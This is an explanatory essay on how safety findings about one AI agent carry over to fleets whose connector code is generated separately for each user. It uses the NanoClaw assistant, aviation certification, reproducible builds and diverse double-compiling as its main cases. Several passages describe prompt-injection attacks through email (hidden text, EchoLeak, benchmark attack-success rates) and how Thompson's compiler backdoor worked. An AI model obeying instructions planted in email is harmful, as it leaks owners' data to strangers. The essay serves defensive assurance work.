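# Safety assurance when no two agent deployments share the same code

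## What a safety claim about many agents assumes

Safety assurance means building justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a system has a particular safety property. For ordinary software, assessors can do most of this work once per version, because every customer runs the same program and the results from testing one copy apply to all of them. Some AI agents, however, run on code that differs from user to user. When a user asks a coding agent to connect an assistant to email or a calendar, the coding agent writes new code, and the next user who makes the same request gets different code. This already happens with NanoClaw, a personal assistant whose code a coding agent rewrites for each user. If a tester finds one of these assistants safe, it isn't obvious what the tester has learned about the others.

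*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act towards goals with limited human input. Its core is a language model, which by itself can only take in and produce text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and lets it act. It sends the model a prompt, carries out any tool call the model writes, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together.

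An integration is the code that connects an agent to an outside service. An email integration, or connector, logs in with the owner's credential, fetches messages, turns them into text for the model, and sends the model's outgoing messages. It is a sensitive component because anyone can put text in front of the model by emailing the owner. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

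A deployment is one running installation of an agent, including its model, code, tools, permissions, instructions and memory. A fleet is all the deployments covered by a single safety claim. When a coding agent writes the integrations, the generator is the model, instructions and procedure that produce them.

### How a finding gets from one copy to the next

In certification, an assessor checks a product against published requirements and issues a certificate that buyers can rely on. The best-known attempt to certify AI agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures agents. It combines an annual audit with quarterly technical retests.

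Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out what a real attacker could make it do. Red-teamers demonstrated the Copilot flaw, for instance, by sending an email containing malicious instructions. Microsoft sells Copilot as one product, so both the finding and the patch mattered to every customer.

In incident analysis, investigators reconstruct the causes of a failure after it happens, partly to explain it and partly to stop it from happening elsewhere. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts those causes into system factors (such as training or the harness), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request).

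All of these methods look closely at one copy, or a few, and draw a conclusion about many. Written out, the step is:

1. A tester or investigator found property P in copy A.
2. Copy B is like A in every respect that bears on P.
3. So B has P.

P can be welcome ("resists this attack") or unwelcome ("leaks the owner's mail"). The form of the argument is the same either way.

US aviation law contains this inference almost word for word. Under *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders owners to fix a product when it finds an unsafe condition in that product and judges the condition "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". These two findings are premises 1 and 2. The order still binds an owner who has modified the affected area of the aircraft. If the modification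 interferes with the required repair, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method.

The rules are stricter about likeness when the finding is that an aircraft is safe. eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires an applicant to show, before the official flight tests, that the test aircraft conforms to the type design, meaning the drawings, materials and processes that define the model. Normally nobody may alter the aircraft between that showing and its presentation for test. An airworthiness approval then certifies that an individual aircraft "conforms to its approved design" and is in a condition for safe operation. Inspectors compare each aircraft with the same drawings, so premise 2 follows without anyone having to compare one aircraft with another.

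This is even easier with software, because a computer can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for coding agents, records the release or source version of the harness and the hash of the program that was run for every trial. Anyone whose copy has the same hash has the same program that was tested.

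Identical code is a very good reason to accept premise 2. The premise requires likeness only in the respects that bear on P, but usually nobody has a full list of those. Identical programs make the list unnecessary, because whichever lines of code matter are the same in each program. This reason doesn't apply to separately generated integrations. Premise 2 may still be true of them, since two connectors written by the same coding agent may well be alike in everything that matters, but somebody now has to give a reason for thinking so.

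Existing assurance schemes mostly leave this step to the reader of the certificate. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data flows, and advises buyers to find out exactly which versions the audit covered. AIUC, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), asks that assessments for high-risk uses name the assessed system, its operating envelope and the changes that require a new assessment. That is sensible for a bank with one agent, but if a rewritten connector counts as such a change, a fleet with 1,000 different connectors needs 1,000 assessments.

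The categories used in incident analysis have a similar problem. Ezell and colleagues describe system factors as the aspects of an agent that stay the same across contexts of use, so a faulty one can cause a whole class of incidents. They include harness code among these factors, but a connector written for one user is harness code that varies across users.

### A thousand email connectors

Suppose 1,000 people each run an assistant on the same model. Each person has asked a coding agent to write an email connector, and no two of the connectors are the same. For simplicity, assume the rest of the harness starts out the same for all 1,000.

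The assistants still have a lot in common. They share a model and a generator, the coding agent that wrote every connector from the same written instructions. The connectors all use the same service interface, the fixed set of requests that the email provider's servers accept. Each assistant may also run in the same kind of container, a sealed-off compartment of the computer with only the files and network access that somebody has granted it.

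They don't share the connector itself, which involves many decisions. One connector may request full control of the mailbox from the provider, while another requests only read access. One may store the login credential in a plain text file. One may pass the model everything in a message, including white text on a white background that a human reader wouldn't see, while another removes such text. Connectors may also use different outside libraries and respond differently when the server times out halfway through sending. The mailboxes, the owners' instructions and the assistants' memories differ too, as they would in any fleet, and each installation keeps changing after the first day.

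Suppose P is the claim that no email from a stranger can make the assistant send the owner's mail to an address the owner hasn't approved. A red team sends 500 attack emails to assistant 1, and all of them fail. If they failed because the model recognised the planted instructions and ignored them, there is a fair case that P also holds for assistant 2, which uses the same model. If they failed because assistant 1's connector happened to strip out hidden text before the model saw it, the result is no evidence about assistant 2. A tester who records only the outcomes can't tell which of these happened.

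The evidence suggests that the 1,000 assistants can't be treated as the same just because only their connectors differ, though this evidence is less direct than it could be. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 test cases three times on each of 14 combinations of model and harness. Each case was an ordinary task with a malicious instruction planted somewhere in the working material. With the model GLM-5.2, the attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs on the harness OpenClaw, 23.8% on Hermes and 12.6% on Nanobot. MiniMax M3 was the safest model on OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest on Nanobot. GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, so the attacks' success there was not simply due to the model missing the danger.

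Configuration, which in this benchmark covers setting up connectors, credentials and policies, was the weakest phase on all three harnesses. A generator does similar work afresh for every user. But OpenClaw and Nanobot are whole products by different developers, and they differ far more than two connectors written from the same instructions. The experiment shows that software outside the model can change attack success by a factor of four, but not how much of that change a connector alone could cause.

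*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that the choice of scaffold (another word for harness) explained 0.5% of the variation in safety scores across 60,112 scored answers from six models, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the three scaffolds moved the average score by less than two percentage points, but some individual models changed much more under the third, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate model calls. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. The splitting step also dropped the answer options from most multiple-choice questions before the model calls received them, and a hastily written connector might drop part of an email in the same way.

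The two results are probably compatible. Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, where a harness mostly passes text along. Bai and colleagues tested attacks that run through files, credentials and permissions, which the harness controls. Property P in the email example is of the second kind. Better models may not solve the problem. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

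### Three kinds of sameness

"The copies are the same" can mean that they have identical code, that they behave identically, or that they obey the same limits. People easily confuse these meanings because all three tend to be true together in mass-produced software. In a fleet of agents, one can be true without the others.

Assistants that run identical code can still act differently and under different restrictions. Suppose two owners run the same connector. The first has told the assistant to forward invoices to an accountant, and the second has told it never to forward anything. The first owner's employer also blocks mail to outside addresses at its server, while the second owner has no such block.

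Two deployments can behave identically and still have different safeguards. For example, a coding agent might write one connector in Python and another in JavaScript, both of which can only read mail. Given the same mailbox, they always pass the model the same text. One runs behind a gateway that would refuse any outgoing message, and the other doesn't. No test of the two connectors will reveal this difference while neither can send mail, but it will matter once somebody adds a send function.

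Two assistants may have the same enforced limit and differ in every other respect. One assistant's connector produces a morning summary, while the other's, with quite different code, drafts and sends replies all day. Both must send through a gateway that rejects any recipient the owner hasn't approved, and neither the assistants nor their generated code can change the gateway.

Even identical code in identical circumstances can behave differently from run to run when it relies on a language model. The model picks its words partly at random, so a test can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed in between, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Anthropic measures this with pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three attempts in a row with probability 0.75³, or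 about 42%.

The same arithmetic applies across a fleet. Suppose all 1,000 assistants are exact copies, each with a 99.9% chance of resisting a certain attack email, and the attacker sends it once to each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that every assistant resists is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So even if B is an exact copy of A, copying ensures only that B has the same probability of failure. A claim that no assistant in the fleet will ever leak needs further evidence.

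### Four ways to repair the inference

One response is to make the copies identical. The developer gives every owner the same connector and a way to confirm that the program they run is the one the assessor examined.

Another approach is to treat the 1,000 connectors as a population. An assessor tests a random sample and makes a statistical claim about the fleet, such as an upper limit on the percentage that leak, rather than a claim about any particular assistant.

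A third approach is to check every connector separately, which removes the need for premise 2 because there is direct evidence for each one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes keeping the checker independent of the coding agent that wrote the program, since an agent that misreads the specification can make the same mistake in both its code and its tests.

The last option is to enforce limits that hold whatever the code does. The assessor then examines the gateway or container that enforces them, and premise 2 becomes the narrower claim that every assistant in the fleet sits behind the same gateway or container.

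## NanoClaw: an assistant whose code is rewritten for each user

NanoClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Gavriel Cohen, a software developer, built it in early 2026 as a safer alternative to OpenClaw, an assistant that had gone viral that January. NanoClaw runs each agent in a container, keeps passwords in a separate credential gateway and prompts the owner to approve sensitive actions. More unusually, it gains new abilities by having a coding agent change its code.

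Cohen (2026) explained the idea on 3 March in *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)*. The basic program could browse the web, read and write files and remember things between sessions, but it had no connection to Gmail, Telegram or Slack. To add one, an owner ran a skill, which at that time consisted of a text file explaining how the integration should work and code files containing a working example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the text and merged the example into the owner's copy of the program.

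The example went in cleanly on a fresh copy. If the copy already had changes, Claude Code had to reconcile the new code with them, so the result depended on what was there before. Owners could also ask for more than the skill contained. Cohen imagines a Spotify skill that covers only the basic connection, where one owner asks Claude Code to add playlists and another asks for podcast speed controls. Cohen writes that each user's NanoClaw "becomes a unique, personalized tool". That is probably truer for an owner with ten skills and several special requests than for one who ran a single skill on a fresh copy.

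The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy liked this approach. In a remark Cohen quotes, he recommended writing "the most maximally forkable repo" and then having skills that "fork it into any desired more exotic configuration". A repo (repository) is a project's stored code with its history of changes. A fork is a copy that somebody develops separately from the original, which programmers call the upstream code.

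OpenClaw users were already doing a looser version of this. OpenClaw contains a small coding agent called Pi, written by Mario Zechner. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Pi* that a user who wants a new feature normally asks the agent to extend itself. Pi writes an extension, reloads it and tests it, repeating these steps until it works. The user can also show Pi somebody else's extension and ask for a similar one with changes. Pi wrote all of Ronacher's extensions, including a to-do list and a code reviewer, and Ronacher replaced ready-made browser tools with a skill that the agent maintains.

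Pi's method is harder to assess than NanoClaw's. Pi stops when the extension works, but a working extension isn't necessarily safe, and two users' extensions for the same job may share no code. A NanoClaw skill at least came with a reference example that a reviewer could examine.

### Can the owner read it all?

Cohen argued that personal code could be safer because its owner could read it. In *Don't trust AI agents*, published on 28 February, Cohen (2026) wrote that NanoClaw had about 3,000 lines of code, while OpenClaw had about 400,000 and more than 70 dependencies (outside packages that a program needs to run). Cohen said that nobody had reviewed all of OpenClaw, but that a competent developer could read through NanoClaw in an afternoon. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes a similar reaction from Karpathy, who counted about 4,000 lines in NanoClaw's core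 and found it "manageable, auditable, flexible".

Cohen also argued that unused code is a security risk. Someone who uses two of OpenClaw's integrations still has all the others installed, and an attacker may be able to reach them. NanoClaw owners have only the integrations they chose, and can inspect each one before adding it.

The argument about unused code is sound, but the one about reading is weaker. The 3,000 lines don't include Anthropic's Agent SDK, the package NanoClaw relies on to run the agent's sessions, so the reader has to take that on trust. The owner must also be a competent developer with an afternoon to spend on reading the code, and more time after every substantial change. The core also grew from 39,800 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads) on 24 March to 43,800 on 15 April, by its developers' count. A week later, they replaced the code altogether.

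A fleet poses a further problem because each owner's reading is evidence about only one copy. If 1,000 owners each read 3,000 lines, they read 3 million lines in total, seven and a half times the length of OpenClaw, and most of that would be the same core read repeatedly. An assessor could read the core once and then read only each owner's changes, which the version-tracking program git can list. But this saves work only if the changes are small and stay separate from the core.

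### DiRienzo's objections

Nick DiRienzo, a NanoClaw user, agreed with Cohen about not trusting agents, but pointed out in *What if NanoClaw skills didn't need to change the codebase?* (2026) that skills were instructions for Claude to modify NanoClaw's most critical code. A program that somebody can understand in an afternoon can no longer be understood that quickly once its owner has added many skills that all alter the core and share a database.

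DiRienzo also worried about security fixes. Once Claude has written a skill into the core of someone's copy, that skill no longer has a version. If a researcher finds a flaw in the Gmail skill, the developers can't announce that version 3 is unsafe and version 4 is fixed, because each owner's code matches neither. Every owner instead needs an agent they trust to watch for vulnerabilities and repair their own copy.

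The most serious objection for safety assurance is that in March 2026 a NanoClaw owner could not look up whether a warning about the Gmail skill applied to them. An airworthiness directive works because owners can look up whether it covers their type of aircraft.

DiRienzo asked why anybody would pay a model to rewrite code when browsers and code editors had used plugins for decades, and built an alternative called NonnaClaw. A NonnaClaw skill consists of setup instructions and a manifest, a short file listing the tool servers the skill needs, and has no code of its own. The servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI models.

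Two additions to the core make this work. A bridge starts the tool servers and checks them for new messages. A scoping proxy between the agent and the bridge limits each agent to certain tools with certain settings. An assistant in a family group chat, for instance, can send messages only to that chat. Without the proxy, an agent with access to a WhatsApp server could write to anyone in the owner's contacts.

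DiRienzo connected existing servers for WhatsApp and GitHub, then asked the assistant over WhatsApp about a recent change on GitHub. About 7,800 lines of skill and messaging code became unnecessary, while the core's size changed by only about 170 lines.

In a fleet of NonnaClaws, 1,000 email integrations could be 1,000 settings files for the same server. An assessor could test the server and the proxy once and then check each settings file, which is far less work than reading 1,000 programs. But DiRienzo called NonnaClaw an experiment and tried it with only two integrations. The tool servers ran on the owner's computer, outside any container, so a flaw in a popular server could do a lot of harm in every copy that used it.

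### From merging to copying

NanoClaw's own method soon changed as well, when skills became git branches on 14 March, according to its changelog (2026). A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, and each skill's branch contained NanoClaw with the integration already added. NanoClaw's documentation from that period included instructions for listing every changed line before merging a branch into an owner's copy. Everyone who added Telegram now started from the same Telegram code, and differences appeared only where that code had to be combined with the owner's other changes.

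Upgrading was still awkward. When the developers replaced a logging library on 27 March, everyone who used NanoClaw with WhatsApp had to merge the WhatsApp code again.

Version 2, a complete rewrite, followed on 22 April. Its skills don't merge anything. NanoClaw's guide to skills describes the procedure for Telegram:

1. The coding agent downloads the registry branch, where the developers keep the code for all messaging integrations.
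2. It copies the Telegram files and their tests into the owner's copy of NanoClaw.
3. It adds one import line to an existing file, so that NanoClaw loads the Telegram code when it starts. Nothing else in the existing code changes.
4. It installs the outside package that the Telegram code needs, at an exact version. NanoClaw's rules forbid asking for a range of versions or for whichever is latest.
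5. It builds the program and runs a registration test, which loads the real list of integrations and checks that Telegram is on it.

A removal file explains how to undo each change. The owner can also safely rerun the installation, because a second run completes any unfinished steps without duplicating the others.

The skill file includes a version of the mechanical steps that an ordinary program can carry out, and NanoClaw's setup wizard uses that version. No language model writes any of the Telegram code when the wizard installs it, so two owners who install Telegram this way from the same state of the registry branch should get identical files, whichever coding agent they use.

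Other skills leave more to the coding agent. Cohen said in a Software Engineering Daily podcast interview, *NanoClaw* (2026), that most messaging skills apply fully deterministically, meaning that the same steps always give the same result. A Spotify skill is only "almost deterministic". It can specify the function where the new code belongs but not the line, because that part of the program differs between owners, so the coding agent has to work out the rest.

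NanoClaw's instructions for skill authors require a registration test that fails if someone deletes the import line or if the outside package is missing. The developers warn against only testing the new function directly, since that test would still pass without the import line. The registration test shows that an integration is connected, but not whether, for example, an email integration removes hidden text or limits where the assistant can send mail.

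The same instructions suggest testing each skill with a small, cheap model and rewriting the skill if the model has trouble following it. This is sensible when the author doesn't know which coding agent the owner will use. The developers also warn that skills run on the owner's computer with all the permissions of the coding session, outside the containers that hold the agents. A malicious skill could therefore do more damage than a malicious email, so they advise reading untrusted skills before running them.

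If no skill provides what owners want, *Customizing NanoClaw*, a document in the project's repository, lets them edit the code directly while they experiment. They should then have a coding agent turn the result into a skill, because a change "isn't really part of your fork until it's a skill". Each skill should include a test for every point where it touches the rest of the program, so that the test fails if an upgrade moves something the skill needs. The developers promise to supply a migration with every breaking change, but they can't protect edits that owners leave in the core.

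Safety doesn't seem to have been the main motive for any of this. *Customizing NanoClaw* says that in most projects every upgrade of a modified copy turns into a "merge fight". In *NanoClaw V2*, Cohen (2026) presents human approvals and communication between agents as the point of the rewrite, and doesn't mention the new kind of skill. In the podcast, Cohen talked about users' frustration with upgrades and the interests of NanoCo, the company behind NanoClaw. NanoCo sets up custom versions for businesses, and Cohen said it already maintained more forks than anyone else. The rule about exact versions is a partial exception, since the developers call it a supply-chain policy, a defence against bad outside packages.

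So the copies became more alike mostly because differences were hard to maintain. This is mildly good news for assurance, since developers of other personalised agents will have the same difficulty whether or not anyone asks them for a certificate.

### Upgrading a copy that nobody else has

Since June 2026, NanoClaw has checked its own code at startup. According to its upgrade guide, each approved upgrade records the version number, the latest commit (a saved set of changes) and a hash of the files. If the running code doesn't match this record, the program won't start. Owners who changed the code on purpose can update the record.

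The check compares each copy only with an earlier version of itself. In a fleet of 1,000, it could show that somebody had altered assistant 412 since its last upgrade, but not that assistants 412 and 413 differed.

During a normal upgrade, the updater prepares the new version in a separate folder while the old one keeps running. It merges the owner's changes with the new upstream code, fetches fresh copies of the installed integrations, builds everything and runs the tests. It switches to the new version only if every step succeeds and the owner confirms, and it goes back to the old version if the new one fails to start properly. Because the tests run on the owner's exact combination of code, even a unique copy gets some testing.

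Fetching fresh integrations also overwrites any edits the owner made to those files. This could remove a flaw the owner introduced by accident, but it would also remove a deliberate protection, such as an edit that strips hidden text from messages, perhaps without the owner noticing. The guide advises owners to save their edits first so they can recover them.

The guide says that "merging gets painful" for copies with deep changes and recommends a migration tool, which the developers added in April. NanoClaw's page on the tool describes two phases. In the first, AI agents separate the files in the owner's copy that belong to skills from the owner's own changes, which they write into a migration guide. They record what the owner wanted for simple changes and include the code itself for unusual ones.

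In the second phase, the tool takes a clean copy of the new upstream version, reinstalls the skills and reproduces the changes in the guide one at a time. It then builds and tests the result in a separate folder and offers a live test with the owner's real data. Finally, it swaps in the new code without changing the owner's data.

This spares the owner a merge, but a model may rewrite some of the code at each migration. Suppose an owner wanted the assistant to ignore mail from outside the company, and the guide records only that wish. The old code checked the sender's address, but the new code might check the display name, which anyone can fake. Both versions fit the guide's description, and the new one could easily pass the build and the standard tests. A safety test run before the migration would then be poor evidence about the assistant after it. The guide does, however, give an assessor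 a readable account of how this copy differs from the standard one, which is hard to extract from a long series of merges.

The changelog shows that updates can create work for people with custom code. On 24 August the developers moved several internal functions, and customised copies that used them stopped compiling until their owners edited the code. The developers supplied a script to find the affected code. With version 2.4.0, on 23 September, they turned the credential gateway into a skill, and NanoClaw would no longer start without a gateway. The updater installed it automatically, but anyone who had merged the new version by hand had to run the skill before restarting.

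An owner notices when a program won't compile or start, but other changes are easier to miss. Version 2.4.0 also moved Claude agents to the model Opus 5.5 unless the owner had chosen a model. After that upgrade, two owners with identical code could be running different models because one of them had chosen a model earlier.

A change in October made the core more uniform across installations. Until then, the updater fetched the newest code, so two owners who upgraded a few days apart could get different versions. Since version 2026.10.0, released on 9 October, it has installed the latest numbered release unless the owner chooses otherwise. Messaging integrations still come from the current state of the registry branch, according to the mid-November version of NanoClaw's guide to skills.

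### What a tester can now carry over

Suppose the 1,000 owners had all installed their email connectors by copying files from a registry branch. An assessor could compare the connectors by hashing their files, since skills have no manifest or state file in which to look up a version number. If 900 connectors matched the one that the red team had tested, a finding that depended only on the connector's code would apply to all 900, and the developers could send their owners the same fix. The other 100 would need separate evidence. In March 2026 the assessor could have made the same comparison, but would have had less reason to expect many matches.

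In July, NanoClaw's *Skills* page listed a Gmail skill that connected agents to a tool server. The developers removed the skill on 13 August, describing it as stale, and named no replacement in the changelog entry. Owners can still connect a tool server of their choice, or use NanoClaw's *Customize* skill to have a coding agent build the integration they describe. Email connectors could therefore still vary a lot between owners. Through the *Customize* skill, the coding agent can also change the assistant's behaviour or the router, the code that determines which agent receives a message.

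Owners who add only standard parts can still end up with an unusual combination. NanoClaw's documentation index lists 19 messaging channels that owners can add, which allows 2¹⁹ (524,288) selections, not counting tools. A tester could cover each channel separately and all 171 pairs, but not every selection. The tests that run during each upgrade partly make up for this because they run on the owner's actual selection, though many of them check only that the parts are connected.

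Agents can edit their own memory freely, but they need an administrator's approval to add packages or tool servers. NanoClaw's *Self Customize* skill, present in every agent's container, also covers changes to standing instructions and passes requests for new source code to a separate builder agent.

Agents also write small programs without going through any of these routes. Cohen said in the podcast that waking an agent every few minutes to check for mail uses a lot of tokens. NanoClaw therefore instructs agents to write a script for frequent tasks that checks whether there is any reason to wake the agent. Two assistants whose connectors have the same hash could still respond to different emails, because one agent's script wakes it for every message and the other's wakes it only for messages from a particular sender.

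## Reproducible builds: showing that a program came from its source

Matching hashes show that two owners have the same program, but not that the program came from the source code an assessor read. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the file that the computer runs. Few people can read an executable, so assessors usually read the source instead. Anyone who judges a program by its source is trusting the compiler and the machine used to compile it.

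In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could abuse this trust. His target was the Unix C compiler, which was itself written in C, so developers used each version to compile the next. He first added code to the compiler that recognised the source of Unix's login program and mistranslated it, so that login would accept a secret password as well as the real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both pieces from the source.

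From then on the source of both programs was clean, but login still had a back door. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source didn't help, because the corrupted compiler did the recompiling and put both pieces back. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) adds that Thompson used the attack successfully against another group at Bell Labs, that nobody there detected it, and that the corrupted compiler never left the company.

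### Building the same program twice

Most attackers don't need anything so elaborate. They can break into the machine on which a developer builds a program and tamper with the result, leaving the published source untouched. Reproducible builds defend against this. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) is a talk on Debian, a large collection of free software built around Linux. It gives the project's definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result.

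When Debian's build machine compiles a package, it also writes a file listing the tools present. An independent rebuilder uses that file to recreate the environment, compiles the same source and compares the hash of the result with that of the package Debian distributes. If the hashes match, either nobody tampered with the original build or somebody corrupted both builds in the same way. Each additional rebuilder who gets the same hash makes such corruption less likely.

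A rebuild can reveal a compromised build machine only if the rebuilder compares the result with the file that users receive. Debian's older test system builds a package twice and checks whether the two results agree, so it finds builds whose output varies but doesn't check the distributed file. Since late 2024, a second system has tried to reproduce the distributed files themselves.

Two honest builds can easily differ, usually for dull reasons:

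| Cause | How it changes the program | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Tools write the current date into the output | Set a standard variable, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, to a fixed date that tools use in place of the clock |
| File order | The operating system lists a folder's files in no fixed order, so an archive can hold them in a different sequence | Sort the list first |
| Build paths | The compiler records the name of the folder it worked in | Use the same folder name everywhere, or have the compiler leave it out |
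| Parallelism | Processor cores finish their shares of the work in varying order, and some tools record the number of cores | Combine results in a fixed order and leave out the number |

Developers can also use a tool that strips details known to vary from a finished build. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists differences between machines that a package has to tolerate, including the clock, the processor, the amount of memory and the kernel version. Some causes are harder to anticipate. According to the Reproducible Builds project's report for May 2026, one developer found that the search program grep matched on one rebuilder but not on another because its build downloaded translations from the internet, and these had changed in the meantime.

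### How often it works

According to Levsen's figures from May 2026, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary Intel and AMD processors in forky, the next Debian release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current one. The rate for trixie's security updates was only 82.7%, but the shortfall came from 15 source packages. A Reproducible Builds project status page lists a rate of 95.4% for forky from the older test system, which deliberately varies the build conditions.

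Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks existing ones that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible may stay for now.

Debian has strict quality rules, so its rates might not carry over to other software. The best evidence on this comes from Nix, a package manager that builds each program from a recipe naming all its inputs, in a sandbox that hides everything else on the machine. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) covers 17 snapshots of nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix recipes, from 2017 to 2023. The researchers ran 709,816 builds and compared the results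 with the files Nix had originally distributed. Over 99% of the packages still built. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69% to 91% and rose over time, apart from a dip in June 2020. A later report by the same researchers gives a rate of up to 93% for 2024.

The rise may be partly an effect of the packages' age. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) (F-Droid study) points out that nobody had tested the old packages when they were new, so some may have become harder to reproduce since then. All the rebuilding took place in 2024, when the oldest packages were seven years old.

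An update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, caused the dip in 2020. It changed how pip compiled files, and the share of reproducible Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%. Malka and colleagues found embedded dates in 14.8% of the mismatches they analysed. The four causes they could detect automatically together explained only 19.7%. Repairs were often accidental. In 93 of 100 randomly chosen fixes, the developers didn't mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates.

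Users benefit from reproducible builds only if their computers check the results. In 2025 Malka and colleagues wrote that the infrastructure for this mostly didn't exist. Since then, *Lila* (2026) has provided a way to collect results from many independent Nix builders, and the Reproducible Builds report for June 2026 includes a demonstration of a Debian system that requests signed confirmation from two rebuilders before installing a package.

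### Checking the compiler

None of this stops Thompson's attack. If every rebuilder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted program and their hashes will match. In *On Binary Distribution Rebuilds*, Josefsson makes this objection to Debian's approach of rebuilding today's packages with older executables that perhaps nobody can rebuild.

Diverse double-compiling deals with the problem by bringing in a second compiler. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out and proved it correct under stated assumptions. Suppose A is the compiler under suspicion, S is its published source, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where A's developers built it by having it compile its own source, the tester does the following:

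1. Compile S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, the build isn't reproducible and the later comparison would mean nothing. A compiler corrupted in Thompson's way passes this check.
2. Compile S with T. The result, B, will differ from A bit for bit, because T translates code in its own way. But B should behave exactly as A is supposed to, because S determines what both of them do.
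3. Compile S with B, giving a second result, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A matches its source S, A and B are two translations of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with A gives A, so compiling S with B must also give A. If A contains Thompson's hidden code, C won't contain it, because A wasn't used in steps 2 and 3, and the comparison will fail.

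T can be slow, and it can even have a back door of its own, provided this doesn't affect the result. An attacker could defeat the test only by corrupting both compilers so that they insert the same code. T must interpret everything in S the way S requires, and the compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

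A match shows that this executable came from this source, so an assessor who has reviewed the source does not have to examine the executable separately. Wheeler stresses that the source may itself contain malicious code, in which case the executable will too, and that another executable with the same name may not match. Levsen likewise tells audiences that building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure.

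### Rebuilding a connector and regenerating it

An email connector written in Python or JavaScript needs no separate executable, because another program runs the source directly. It still needs a build in the broad sense used by Malka and colleagues, which includes assembling the environment a program runs in. For a connector, this means installing the right version of the language and the outside packages. Those packages can carry malware. After waves of malicious uploads to a repository for Arch Linux users in 2026, the developer kpcyrd noticed that every incident they looked at had delivered its malware through a JavaScript package with a script that runs automatically on installation. Saving a connector's own code without fixing which packages it installs would still allow this kind of attack.

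Making the connector again could mean rebuilding it or regenerating it. Rebuilding repeats the installation from the saved code, while regenerating has the model write the code again from the prompt. The two are easy to tell apart in *Vibenix* (2026), which describes an AI agent that writes recipes for Nix to carry out in its sandbox. Once somebody has saved a recipe, later builds don't need the model.

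Regenerating is much less dependable. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and the output should therefore be the same every time.

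Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines traced the cause in September 2025, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results each time, which is evidence against many engineers' explanation that the variation came from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

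They found that the variation comes from other people's requests. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the chip divides up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the service is, which the user can't see or control. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards.

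To measure the effect, the researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and as "New York City" in the other eight. Similarly, a coding agent might choose one email library in one run and a different one in another, and the two resulting connectors would share little code.

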